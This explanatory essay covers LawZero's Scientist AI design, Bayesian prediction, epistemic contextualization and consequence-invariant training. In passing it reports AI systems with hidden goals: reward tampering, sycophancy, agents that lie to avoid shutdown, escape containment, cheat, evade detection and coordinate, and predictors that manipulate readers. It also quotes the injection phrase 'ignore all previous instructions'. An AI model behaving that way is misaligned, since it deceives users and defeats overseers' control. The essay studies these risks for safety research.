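# Can an AI that only predicts be free of hidden goals? The case for and against a disinterested predictor

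## What is a disinterested predictor, and why would anyone want one?

A disinterested predictor is a proposed kind of AI that answers questions with probabilities and has no stake in what follows from its answers. The most developed version is the Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in 2025, which is still building it. The design responds to the worry that current training methods may leave an AI with aims nobody chose, and that its answers may not reveal them.

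Suppose a drug company asks two AI systems whether a new drug is safe. The first weighs the evidence and returns a probability of 69%. The second weighs the same evidence, calculates that the regulator will approve the drug only if the figure is above 95%, and returns 97%. The first is a predictor, a system that only takes a question and returns a probability. The second is an agent, a system that chooses its outputs because of the outcomes it expects them to produce.

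The second system could have learned to win approvals without anyone telling it to. Perhaps its developers trained it on ratings from company staff, who gave better ratings to reports that ended in an approval. Training would then have pushed the system towards answers that get drugs approved, though no answer mentions that aim. This is a hidden goal, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify and may not see in the system's answers. LawZero calls it implicit agency, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) posits that it is the root cause of AI systems steering people towards outcomes that neither developers nor users intended. One answer will not expose it, since both systems would have said 97% if the evidence for the drug had been overwhelming.

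A predictor can still know a lot about agents. It can estimate how likely the company is to hide a bad trial, or what the regulator will do after reading the predictor's own answer. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. A predictor is disinterested when its knowledge of consequences plays no part in choosing the number it returns. LawZero hopes to achieve this through consequence-invariant training, in which no signal rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers.

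### The three pillars of agency

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, describes agency as coming in degrees and resting on three "pillars".

- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to it. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing.
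- **Intelligence** is the ability to learn, remember and reason from what one knows.

The Scientist AI design pursues intelligence but tries to limit affordances and goal-directedness. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which set out the design, claims that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers the paper describes, and that removing any one would therefore deal with most ways of losing control of it. The design restricts two for redundancy. The 2026 overview claims only that removing any one "substantially reduces" the risk.

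The weaker claim seems right, at least for affordances. A predictor only returns a number, but a regulator can rely on that number to allow a drug onto the market. The 2025 paper concedes that an AI confined to a sealed computer can still affect the world through the people who operate it. A very capable predictor that many people consulted would have considerable influence, even if its output were narrow. The case for a disinterested predictor therefore depends mostly on whether training can keep it from becoming goal-directed.

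### Where the 69% comes from

The first system's answer follows from a short calculation. Suppose that of every 1,000 drugs that reach this stage, 100 turn out to be unsafe. Before any test, then, the probability that a new drug is unsafe is 10%. This starting probability is the prior. A laboratory test flags 80% of unsafe drugs, and it also wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. Among the 1,000 drugs it will flag 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and 180 of the 900 safe ones, 260 in all. If the test flags the new drug, the probability that the drug is unsafe becomes

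P(unsafe | flag) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 80/260 ≈ 31%,

which leaves 69% for safe. These updated probabilities are the posterior, or Bayesian posterior, after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem gives the rule for the update. Once the prior, the data and the test's error rates are fixed, there is one right answer, and it doesn't depend on who gains from it.

The Scientist AI would apply the same rule to whole theories about the world. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose a prior that favours simple theories, in which a theory's weight shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. (If each extra bit halves the weight, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight, and must predict the data about a thousand times better to draw level.) To answer a question, the system averages the predictions of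 all the theories, each weighted by its posterior probability. Suppose two theories explain the trial results equally well and start with equal priors. One puts the chance that the drug harms the liver at 90%, the other at 10%. The average is 50%, which a cautious regulator would want to know. Ordinary training can leave a neural network committed to one of the two theories, and so confident without good reason. Averaging over every theory would take far too much computation, so LawZero plans to train a neural network to approximate the result.

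One way to check such a system is to test its calibration, meaning whether things happen about as often as its probabilities imply. If the first system is calibrated, about 69% of the drugs it gives a 69% chance of being safe should prove safe. But a forecaster could ignore the laboratory test, answer 90% for every drug, and still be calibrated, since 900 drugs in 1,000 are safe.

A proper scoring rule asks for more. It is a way of scoring forecasts under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, provided that the forecast does not affect the outcome. The Brier score is a common example. The penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, where "safe" counts as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. A forecaster who thinks the drug is safe with probability 0.69, and who announces some number *q*, expects a penalty of

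0.69 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.31 × *q*².

Announcing 0.69 gives an expected penalty of about 0.214, and announcing 0.97 gives about 0.292. Announcing any other number *q* adds (*q* − 0.69)² to the 0.214, so exaggerating in either direction raises the expected penalty. This assumes that the announcement doesn't affect the outcome. If announcing 97% made the drug safer, say because doctors then watched their patients more closely, the calculation would change.

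Scoring rules also help explain what LawZero means by goal-directedness. Fornasiere and colleagues contrast two classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes. The first learns by log likelihood, which amounts to a proper scoring rule in which the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to what happened. They say this classifier is not goal-directed. The second learns under the same rule, except that its designers have doubled the weight on one class, and they say it does have a preference. In the drug example, doubling the weight on "safe" moves the report that scores best from 69% to 1.38/1.69, or about 82%, with no change in the evidence.

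Calling this a goal stretches the word a little, because the second classifier overstates safety but has no plan and does nothing to bring about a safe drug or an approved one. Still, the example shows that a seemingly harmless choice in the training objective can bias every answer, and that choosing a different objective can remove this kind of bias. It is harder to say whether that would also work for a bias that develops inside a large network without anyone having put a weight in the objective.

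### Honest and wrong

Suppose a human forecaster has read every trial of a drug and tells the regulator that she is 97% sure it is safe. A year later, the drug turns out to damage the livers of people with a rare gene that nobody in the trials carried. Her forecast was honest, because she reported what she believed, but it was not truthful in the sense of saying what is in fact true. A salesman who calls a drug safe while believing it is dangerous is dishonest, but his claim is truthful if the drug happens to be safe.

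LawZero uses "honest" in a more technical way. In the 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers are calibrated, fair and non-strategic, meaning that they are determined by the prior, the data and the range of models it can represent, and not by any preference about the answers' effects. They acknowledge that an honest predictor can still make mistakes. The posterior can be wrong because the data are too thin, the prior is poor, or no theory the system can express fits the world. The network may also fail to reach the posterior because computing power is limited. More computing power helps only with this last problem, so it would not have helped the forecaster learn about a gene that was missing from her data.

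So an honest Scientist AI could help to put a dangerous drug on the market. This limits what "safety from honesty" can offer, and LawZero leaves such errors outside its formal safety argument. The technical definition also differs from everyday usage because we ordinarily call people honest when their words match their beliefs, while LawZero's definition compares the system's answers with a mathematical standard outside the system. It leaves open whether anything inside the network counts as a belief, and whether the answers match it.

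### From oracles and tools to a scientist

The idea is older than today's language models. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. They had in mind a superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability, whose goals might be flawed, and they reviewed methods for controlling it. They found that even an AI confined to answering questions presents considerable challenges.

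In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an organisation that worked on the risks of advanced AI. One of his objections, which a later post reprints as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise.

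*Tools versus agents*, another post from that debate, quotes his definitions. A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data, and summarises the calculation for a person to read. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. The post imagines that an AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans. One is to kill everyone, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If the AI is only a tool, a person can read both plans and reject the first. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traces this use of "tool" to a discussion in July 2011, and he doubts that tools would stay tools for long.

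Karnofsky's tool differs from LawZero's predictor because it searches for the action that scores highest, as an agent does. The tool and the agent differ only in who acts on the result. In terms of the three pillars, Karnofsky removes affordances. Asked how to get a drug approved, his tool would work out the most effective way and print it. LawZero's predictor would only estimate the probability that a given statement is true. If a user wanted a search over possible actions, separate code that people can inspect would have to conduct it.

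Bengio, Cohen and their colleagues introduced the Scientist AI under that name in a February 2025 paper, and they acknowledge its similarity to the earlier oracles. The design has two parts: a world model, which proposes causal theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. LawZero launched in June 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*, *Fortune*). The formal safety argument followed in June 2026, and its central theorem concerns how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee.

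The main change since 2012 is when safety measures are applied. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier work on oracles tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, whereas LawZero wants to train the AI under containment and make it very improbable that it ever acquires preferences. Their 2025 paper illustrates the problem with containment by comparing some current safety methods to building a cage around a bear cub without knowing whether it will hold the adult, in part because nobody has seen an adult.

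This change is attractive because a system that wants nothing has no reason to try to escape containment. But LawZero then has to show that training leaves no preference behind in a network too large for anyone to read, whereas someone who relies on containment has to show that the containment will hold. As a second defence, the design includes a guardrail that estimates the harm an output might do and blocks it above a set threshold. The guardrail is the same predictor in another role, however, so any preference left by training could bias the estimates of harm as well as the answers.

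### Why current training is under suspicion

Existing language models already answer questions about drugs. LawZero wants an alternative because it thinks either of the two stages in which developers train these models could give a model goals nobody intended.

In the first stage the model learns to continue text that people wrote. People write to persuade, sell, flatter, confess and defend themselves, so a model that continues their sentences well has to reproduce behaviour that serves those ends. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that the model learns to imitate every kind of person in its training text, and that the wording of a request can affect which kind it imitates. Some of these people, in an AI's position, would lie to avoid being switched off. Instructing the model to make only true statements does not guarantee that it will, because in human writing people who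 promise to tell the truth sometimes then say something false.

In the second stage, developers use reward to make outputs that score well more likely. The scores often come from human raters or from other models that predict what those raters would like. One familiar result is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which training strengthens because flattery can earn good ratings.

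The 2025 paper also describes a less obvious failure, which can occur even when the reward is exactly right. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent in a video game by rewarding it if and only if it collected a coin. During training, the coin was normally at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one during training but not after the coin was moved.

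Bengio and colleagues fear that a more capable agent might do something worse, which they call reward tampering. They compare such an agent to the bear, which does tricks for fish until it is strong enough to take the fish from the trainer's hands. An AI that maximises reward and could reach the computer memory where its reward is stored would do best to overwrite it and then prevent anyone from switching it off. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to keep running and gain control of its surroundings, so the problem can arise even if nobody chooses a bad goal. However, the direct evidence in their paper is limited to weak forms of tampering by AI models, in scenarios that researchers engineered for the purpose.

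In 2026, evidence also came from outside such scenarios. Bengio's post of 11 September, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyber attacks. Bengio cites, among other reports, OpenAI's own account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an investigation of the same incident by METR, which evaluates AI systems. He attributes the agents' behaviour to both stages of training, arguing that agents with overlapping goals do better if they cooperate and that self-preservation is a constant theme in the human writing they learned from.

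Bengio offers this as a set of hypotheses, and he leads an organisation that promotes an alternative. The incidents show that unauthorised, goal-directed behaviour is a practical problem in the agents companies now build. They can't show which stage of training caused this behaviour, because those models had gone through both, and they provide little evidence about how a system trained in another way would behave.

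A company that runs an AI agent would want an independent check before each risky step. It might ask whether running a piece of code will do damage, and it would want the answer from something with no interest in the step going ahead. Bengio and colleagues list this as one of three uses for the Scientist AI, along with helping scientists and helping researchers build more capable AI safely. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio summarized the underlying idea as "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety".

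Reward and human writing are both suspected sources of hidden goals, but reward is easier to give up. LawZero can decline to train its predictor by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its behaviour. But as Fornasiere and colleagues concede, much of the knowledge that a Scientist AI would need is in text that people wrote for their own purposes.

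## How could a model learn from human text without imitating human aims?

Suppose a chemical company announces that its new compound is safe. In the first stage of training, a language model receives the announcement as a string of words and predicts each word from the ones before it. Its developers score the predictions by log likelihood and adjust the network to improve the score. Log likelihood is a proper scoring rule, so the model scores best when its probabilities match how often writers in that position use each word. If 84.5% of companies in this position write "safe", a perfectly trained model gives "safe" a probability of 84.5%.

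That figure counts both companies whose compounds are safe and companies that call a dangerous compound safe because they want to sell it. A larger network or more text would only bring the model closer to 84.5%. The model may learn a good deal of chemistry, since the facts about a compound affect what people write about it, but it isn't trained to estimate how likely the compound is to be safe. If a user types "Is this compound safe?", the model estimates what someone would write next, who could be a toxicologist or the company's press officer.

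Fornasiere and colleagues point out that human writing can be false as well as shaped by its writers' purposes. If someone flooded the internet with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, ordinary training would produce a model that repeats the claim, and every added page would make the model harder to correct. LawZero's remedy starts from the observation that even when a statement is false, it is true that a certain source made it at a certain time.

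### Recording who said what

LawZero would therefore rewrite the data before training, a step it calls epistemic contextualization. In their 2026 paper on the safety argument, Bengio and colleagues require every record to be either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, a computer program's output, or a proven statement. A communication act states that a named source said something, with the venue and date. Anything that doesn't qualify as a factual observation becomes a communication act.

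In one of their examples, the Flat Earth Society explains gravity in its FAQ by saying that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The rewritten record would be that the society's FAQ contained this claim in 2025, which is true. Similarly, the company's announcement would become "The maker stated in June 2026: the compound is safe". That record stays true even if the compound turns out to be poisonous.

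The two kinds of record differ in form, so the network can easily tell them apart. The factual form can also state a hypothesis whose truth nobody has observed, such as "the compound is safe", and users would ask their questions in this form. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", to which the predictor assigns a probability of 0.05. A language model can also compute probabilities for that sentence, but they measure how likely its words are to follow one another rather than the chance of rain.

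Recording a claim as a factual observation can do a lot of damage. If the pipeline did this with "the compound is safe", the system would assign the statement a probability of 100%, and no later test could lower it. The opposite mistake, recording a sound measurement as somebody's claim, only wastes some information, so the cautious default makes sense. Bengio and colleagues still expect rare errors, and recommend checking data quality and withholding answers more readily where safety is at stake.

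The exact line between factual statements and communication acts is less clear. The formal definition counts only measurements, computations and proofs as factual. LawZero also lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, although researchers inferred it from many studies rather than measuring it directly. Yet Bengio and colleagues treat published scientific theories as communication acts, so that the system need not accept the current consensus. The choice matters because the system could revise the statement about smoking only if it had entered the data as a claim.

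Contextualization might also help protect the system from manipulation. In a common attack on language models, someone hides a line such as "ignore all previous instructions" in a document. The Scientist AI would receive this as a record that somebody wrote those words, and it would not have been trained to obey them. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection, since an attacker could still corrupt the training data on a large scale or tamper with the rewriting program.

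### From the claim to the compound

A model that learned only from records of claims would become good at predicting claims. LawZero therefore requires that whenever a record shows that someone asserted X, the system must consider "X is true" as one of the latent variables that might explain the record (Requirement 4.6 in the paper). A latent variable is a fact that nobody observed directly and that the system has to infer. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio explained that this makes the network assign a probability to the underlying claim, even in fields where all the data are people's statements.

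Suppose that 70% of compounds like this one are safe. The maker says "safe" with probability 0.95 if its compound is safe and 0.6 if it is not. The probability of the announcement is then

P(maker says "safe") = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.665 + 0.18 = 0.845,

which is the 84.5% that a language model would learn. The Scientist AI would have to answer a different question:

P(safe | maker says "safe") = 0.665 / 0.845 ≈ 0.79.

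The announcement has moved the probability only from 70% to 79%, because most makers of unsafe compounds would have said the same. Now suppose that an independent laboratory tests the compound. Its test returns "safe" with probability 0.9 for a safe compound and 0.1 for an unsafe one. If the result is "safe", the probability rises to

(0.79 × 0.9) / (0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.1) ≈ 0.97.

The table also shows what happens when there is no test and when the test result is "unsafe". It assumes that the maker speaks without knowing the result.

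| Test result | Chance that the maker will say "safe" | Chance that the compound is safe, before the maker speaks | Chance that the compound is safe, after the maker says "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 84.5% | 70% | 79% |
| "Safe" | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| "Unsafe" | 67% | 21% | 29% |

The answers to the two questions differ most after a failed test. The compound then has only a 21% chance of being safe, but there is still a 67% chance that the maker will call it safe. A model that imitates makers would probably call it safe too.

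The Scientist AI still knows about the maker's motives, but it would use that knowledge to discount the sales pitch rather than to write one, as a language model would. The motives are the reason for the 0.6, and without that figure the system couldn't judge how much weight to give the announcement. If makers of unsafe compounds said "safe" as often as makers of safe ones, the announcement would carry no information and the probability would stay at 70%.

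A user could still ask the system to write the pitch. Bengio and colleagues argue that rewriting the data loses no information, because a user could recover an ordinary language model's predictions by asking what a source will say next. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest allowing only questions in the factual form and refusing questions about how agents would behave. This would stop a user from asking, for instance, what an expert chemist in the user's position would do to make LSD.

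Suppose that ten news sites repeat the maker's announcement. If the system treated them as ten independent sources, each as reliable as the maker, the probability of "safe" would climb from 70% to 99.6%. If it recognised that all ten had copied the same press release, the probability would stay at 79%. Labels that supply names and dates are therefore not enough to correct for a flood of flat-Earth pages, because the system still has to learn from the data which sources are reliable and which repeat each other.

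### The Explainer

In the compound example there was one latent variable, and the example simply stated its probabilities. A real question could involve thousands of unobserved facts, far too many to consider together. LawZero's design therefore includes an Explainer, a trained model that proposes a small set of latent statements relevant to the question. The predictor then gives probabilities to those statements. (Fornasiere and colleagues call the two parts the generator and the estimator.)

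Suppose a user asks whether the regulator will withdraw the compound within five years. The Explainer proposes "the compound is safe" as a relevant statement, and the predictor gives it 79%. If the compound is safe, the predictor puts the chance of withdrawal at 2%, and if it is not, at 40%. The system now draws possible explanations at random in line with these probabilities. In ten draws, the compound might be safe in eight and unsafe in two. The average chance of withdrawal is then

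(8 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.40) / 10 = 9.6%.

The exact figure is 10.1%, and more draws would tend to bring the average closer to it. Real explanations would contain several statements, perhaps linked in a chain, such as "the maker saw signs of liver damage" and "the maker left them out of its report". A user could read these statements alongside the answer.

If the predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent with one another, the direct answer would already be 10.1% and averaging would add nothing. But a neural network's quick answers are often inconsistent, especially on unfamiliar questions. Bengio and colleagues compare the direct answer to fast, intuitive thinking and the averaged answer to slow, explicit reasoning. In their example, a good sketch of a proof may justify more confidence in a mathematical conjecture than a guess from the axioms alone. They say the Explainer only saves computation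 and is "not an independent source of truth".

The Explainer is also used during training, when it has to propose "the compound is safe" for the record of the maker's announcement. The predictor's probability for that statement affects how well the system predicts the record. When the system predicts badly, training adjusts this probability along with the others. If later records describe factory workers falling ill after handling the compound, a high probability of "safe" makes those records hard to explain, so training lowers it. The network could therefore learn about the compound even though no record states whether it is safe.

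Fornasiere and colleagues hold the Explainer to a lower safety standard than the predictor because, they argue, a misleading argument does no harm if a neutral judge evaluates it. They compare the arrangement to a court that weighs charges brought by the police. The comparison works only for arguments the Explainer actually makes. If the Explainer never proposed "the maker left out a bad result", the predictor would rely on its quick answer about withdrawal, and any mistake in that answer would go uncorrected. Safety therefore also depends on the Explainer proposing the statements that matter. Whether the explanations match what happens inside the network is a separate problem.

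### Would "true" keep its meaning?

The compound example took the 70%, 95% and 60% as given, but a network has to learn such figures, and records of claims are not enough to settle them. A more sceptical network might estimate that only 30% of these compounds are safe, and that makers say "safe" with probability 0.95 if they are and 0.8 if they are not. It would give the announcement a probability of 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.845, the same as the original network, and so predict announcements exactly as well. But after a "safe" announcement, it would give the compound only a 34% chance of being safe, instead of 79%.

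Measurements can show which network is more accurate. If the laboratory tests 100 such compounds, the original network predicts that about 66 will come back "safe", and the sceptical network predicts about 34. But no such measurements exist for many subjects. Bengio says in the interview that on most topics where people would want predictions, including psychology, history and what people actually want, there is no established truth to train on, only what people have said. Without any observed facts, a statement in factual form might come to mean something else. For example, "the compound is safe" could come to mean "people generally accept that the compound is safe".

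Bengio and colleagues raise a version of this objection themselves, and their answer rests on an assumption that they call factual latent dominance. It holds that, with enough data, the theories with the most weight in the posterior will typically give a central role to facts about the world, and not just to what people say. They have three reasons for expecting this:

- The state of the world usually causes people's beliefs, and beliefs cause what they say. A theory that includes the underlying facts should therefore predict their statements better.
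- One fact can explain many statements at once. If the compound damages the liver, that accounts for the complaints of patients, the warnings of doctors and the worried emails inside the company. A theory without this fact would need a separate explanation for each, and the prior favours shorter theories.
- Facts constrain one another. Two people can make contradictory claims, and both records will be true. The compound cannot be both safe and unsafe, so any answer about it has to fit with everything else the system infers.

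The argument from brevity is strong against a theory that explains every statement separately, but weaker against one built on common opinion. "People generally accept that the compound is safe" is also a single statement that can explain what patients, doctors and companies say. In most human writing, accepted opinion and truth agree. They differ where people share a mistake, which is also where an independent predictor would be most useful.

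LawZero replies that many things tie a factual statement to its intended meaning. Under Requirement 4.6, the network practices using the factual form in every field, and it learns what the form means from scientific data where measurements exist. The same words also appear in paraphrases, translations, contradictions and logical consequences, and a hidden second meaning would have to fit all of these. Bengio and colleagues expect such a meaning to need a longer description and to explain the data less well. Where little ties a statement to its intended meaning, they want the system to express uncertainty or give no answer.

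This makes an arbitrary change of meaning unlikely. A shift from "true" to "generally accepted" is a harder case, because accepted opinions also survive translation and mostly agree with their own logical consequences. Nor would uncertainty protect the user if the network had learned the wrong meaning with confidence. The paper doesn't claim to have proved the point. Its authors call these assumptions premises that somebody would have to validate, and they propose several tests:

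- **Minimal pairs** are questions that differ in one respect only. After the announcement, "The maker said the compound is safe" should get a probability close to 100%, and "The compound is safe" should get 79%.
- **Paraphrase and translation tests** check that the answer stays at 79% when the question uses other words or another language.
- **Contradiction and entailment tests** check that the answers fit together. If "safe" gets 79%, "not safe" should get 21%, and "safe for adults and children" shouldn't get more than "safe for adults".
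- **Cross-domain tests** use the factual form for kinds of statement that the system met mostly as claims during training.

They also suggest reading samples of the Explainer's output to check whether its explanations actually rely on facts. A system that had learned to identify what is generally accepted, instead of what is true, could pass the paraphrase and contradiction tests. It could also pass the minimal pair test, since one maker's announcement doesn't make a claim generally accepted. The cross-domain test is the most promising way to catch such a system. Researchers could remove all laboratory results for one class of compounds from the training data, leave in what people said about them, and then compare the system's answers with the missing results. The most informative compounds would be those that people wrongly believed to be safe. But researchers can't run this check on questions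 about what a person secretly intended, because nobody has the correct answers to compare against.

### Contested and moral claims

Some sentences don't describe the world. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, and "Red is the best colour" expresses a preference in the form of a claim. Contextualization turns both into records of who said them. Bengio and colleagues would treat "torture is wrong" the same way, and they argue that this avoids taking sides in philosophy. Philosophers disagree about whether moral sentences state facts or only express attitudes, but both sides can agree that a certain person said "torture is wrong".

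The records may be neutral, but it is harder to stay neutral when assigning probabilities. If "torture is wrong" is a claim, Requirement 4.6 obliges the system to estimate the probability that it is true, but if it expresses an attitude, there is nothing to assign a probability to. Someone has to decide which it is, and so take a side on whether moral statements can be true or false. The paper limits this problem by claiming accuracy only for statements that are definitely true or false, and it doesn't guarantee that the system would arrive at the moral truth. The system could still estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle that a user has spelled out, though, as LawZero notes, it would not care about the principle.

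### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio and colleagues describe what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. Their tasks for future work include measuring how well contextualization works and testing the assumptions about meaning. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that work on the Scientist AI was under way and that LawZero would test each component at increasing scales.

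An experiment on LawZero's *Research* page tested whether language models can notice interference with their own internal activity. Fornasiere, Bronzi, Kitts and colleagues took models with 8 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. While a model processed a chosen sentence, the researchers either blanked out some of its internal signals, a technique called dropout, or added random noise to them. They then asked it multiple-choice questions, such as which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. Since some developers use dropout during training, the researchers discuss whether a model might be able to tell that it is in training. The result is relevant to how far anyone can trust a model's behaviour in tests, but not to whether a model can distinguish facts from claims.

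The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested using existing language models to label who said what and to compile a first set of well-established facts, then training a rough early version. Bengio said that this was "exactly the plan", but added that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to such a system because it wouldn't meet all the conditions. LawZero may start with small models or by fine-tuning existing ones (training them further on new data). The full design rules out starting from a trained language model, which would already have learned to imitate people. A fine-tuned prototype could show whether contextualized data make answers more accurate or more honest, but not whether a system that had never learned to continue ordinary text could become equally capable.

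LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale. The announcement included no results. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic magazine article from November 2026.

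## Does training on prediction alone give a system any reason to influence the world?

LawZero rewrites its training data so that a predictor won't copy the aims of human writers. But training the predictor for accuracy could also give it an aim, since it could score better by making the world easier to forecast.

Suppose a news site uses a system to predict whether a reader will click on politics or sport, and he clicks on each half the time. The best forecast is 50%, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The site then fills the top of his page with politics for months, until he clicks on politics 90% of the time. The best forecast is then 90%, with an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but forecasts still score better when the reader is easier to predict.

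Training on prediction alone rewards a system for influencing the world only if its outputs can affect the outcomes used to score it. If a website trains a system to predict last year's clicks, its forecasts can't change those clicks, so it can score better only by predicting better. If the site scores it on the clicks of readers whose pages it helped to arrange, it can also score better by changing the readers. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike named this effect auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's input data that its own behaviour causes.

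An incentive is "present" if some behaviour would improve a system's performance. It is "hidden" if the system would not learn that behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. A present incentive can stay hidden because many training methods adjust a system only to reduce its current error, while changing a reader would reduce its error only later.

### Experiments with a built-in incentive

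Krueger and colleagues built a very small prediction problem to find out when such an incentive stays hidden. At each step the system predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A system that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. One that always predicts 0 and 0.51 has an expected error of about 2.26 on the first step, because the distorted forecast adds 0.26, but only 1.26 on each later step, because the first number is then always zero.

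With ordinary training, which adjusts a system's parameters to reduce its current error, the systems almost never learned to distort their forecasts. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many systems side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, large populations often learned the distortion, even though the scoring rule was the same and each system still learned only from its current error. Systems that happened to distort had lower errors later on, so the procedure copied them.

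The incentive sometimes had an effect even without this copying. In another test, cooperating lost an agent half a point immediately but gained it a full point on the next move. Its learning method counted only the immediate reward, so the agent should have stopped cooperating, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it was often cooperating again when the point from its previous cooperation arrived, and the method credited that point to the current move.

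In a simulated news site, population-based training made forecasts accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among systems that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker systems could not exploit the incentive. The simulation was built so that showing a topic always increased interest in it, so we can't infer much about the size of the effect on real sites. The researchers also tested a remedy called context swapping, which repeatedly moves each system to a different copy of the environment so that another system benefits from any changes it makes. This mostly worked in the two small tests but failed on the simulated news site.

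These results suggest that even with a good scoring rule, the procedure that decides which systems to keep can reward influence.

### No reward for consequences

Requirement 3.36 in LawZero's 2026 safety argument, by Bengio and colleagues, forbids any training signal that "rewards, penalizes, ranks, or selects" a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. The requirement applies to the objective, to the rule for updating the network, and to the choice among checkpoints, the copies of the network that developers save during training. It covers predicted and desired consequences as well as real ones, so it also forbids rewarding a predictor for good outcomes in a simulation.

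The news site would break LawZero's rule if it kept the checkpoint whose forecasts led readers to fewer hoaxes, even with good intentions, or the one with the lowest error on live readers. The second choice rewards a predictor for making readers more predictable, even though it looks like ordinary quality control. To follow the rule, the site would have to compare checkpoints on a fixed set of old records.

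The rule still lets the predictor learn about consequences. If publishing a forecast of 90% would lead a reader to hoaxes, training penalises the predictor for getting the probability of that outcome wrong, but neither rewards nor penalises it for bringing the outcome about. The guardrail is meant to withhold the forecast.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, conclude that the design removes incentives to manipulate people, conceal information or acquire influence. They are right about what training rewards, though a goal might still arise without being rewarded. The rule also does not make a predictor try to keep people as they are. Krueger and colleagues note that having no incentive to change people's preferences differs from having an incentive to preserve them. They add that having no incentive to change them is often better, since people sometimes change their minds because of good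 evidence.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that one way to follow the rule is to split the objective in two. The first part trains the predictor's explanations of the existing data. The second part trains its forecasts to agree with those explanations, without allowing the explanations to be adjusted to fit the forecasts. Training could then never change the predictor's account of the past to improve its score on questions about the future.

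### Relabelling the future

The informal rule is that training must not favor a predictor *because of* its consequences, but it can be hard to tell whether a complicated objective breaks this rule. Bengio and colleagues therefore also propose a mathematical test. If training does not favor either of two futures, swapping their labels should not change how training runs.

Suppose that a company will build a factory in either Ashby or Barton, and nothing in the past makes one more likely than the other. Consider a relabelling, written σ, that swaps the future in which Ashby gets the factory with the matching future in which Barton does, along with everything that follows from each. Definition 5.1 in the paper allows any reversible relabelling of possible worlds that meets two conditions:

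- It preserves the prior, so that P₀(σE) = P₀(E) for every event E.
- It leaves the past of every world unchanged, including the training data.

Relabelling also turns a predictor Q into another predictor, σQ, which answers each question as Q would answer the relabelled one. If *y* is the statement in question and *x* is the context, then

(σQ)(*y* | *x*) = Q(σ*y* | σ*x*).

If Q gives Ashby 70%, for example, σQ gives Barton 70%. Definition 5.2 then says what it means to be consequence-invariant, with each condition holding for every allowed σ:

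- A predictor is consequence-invariant if Q = σQ.
- A training objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ).
- A training process is consequence-invariant if a step from σQ to σQ′ is exactly as likely as a step from Q to Q′.

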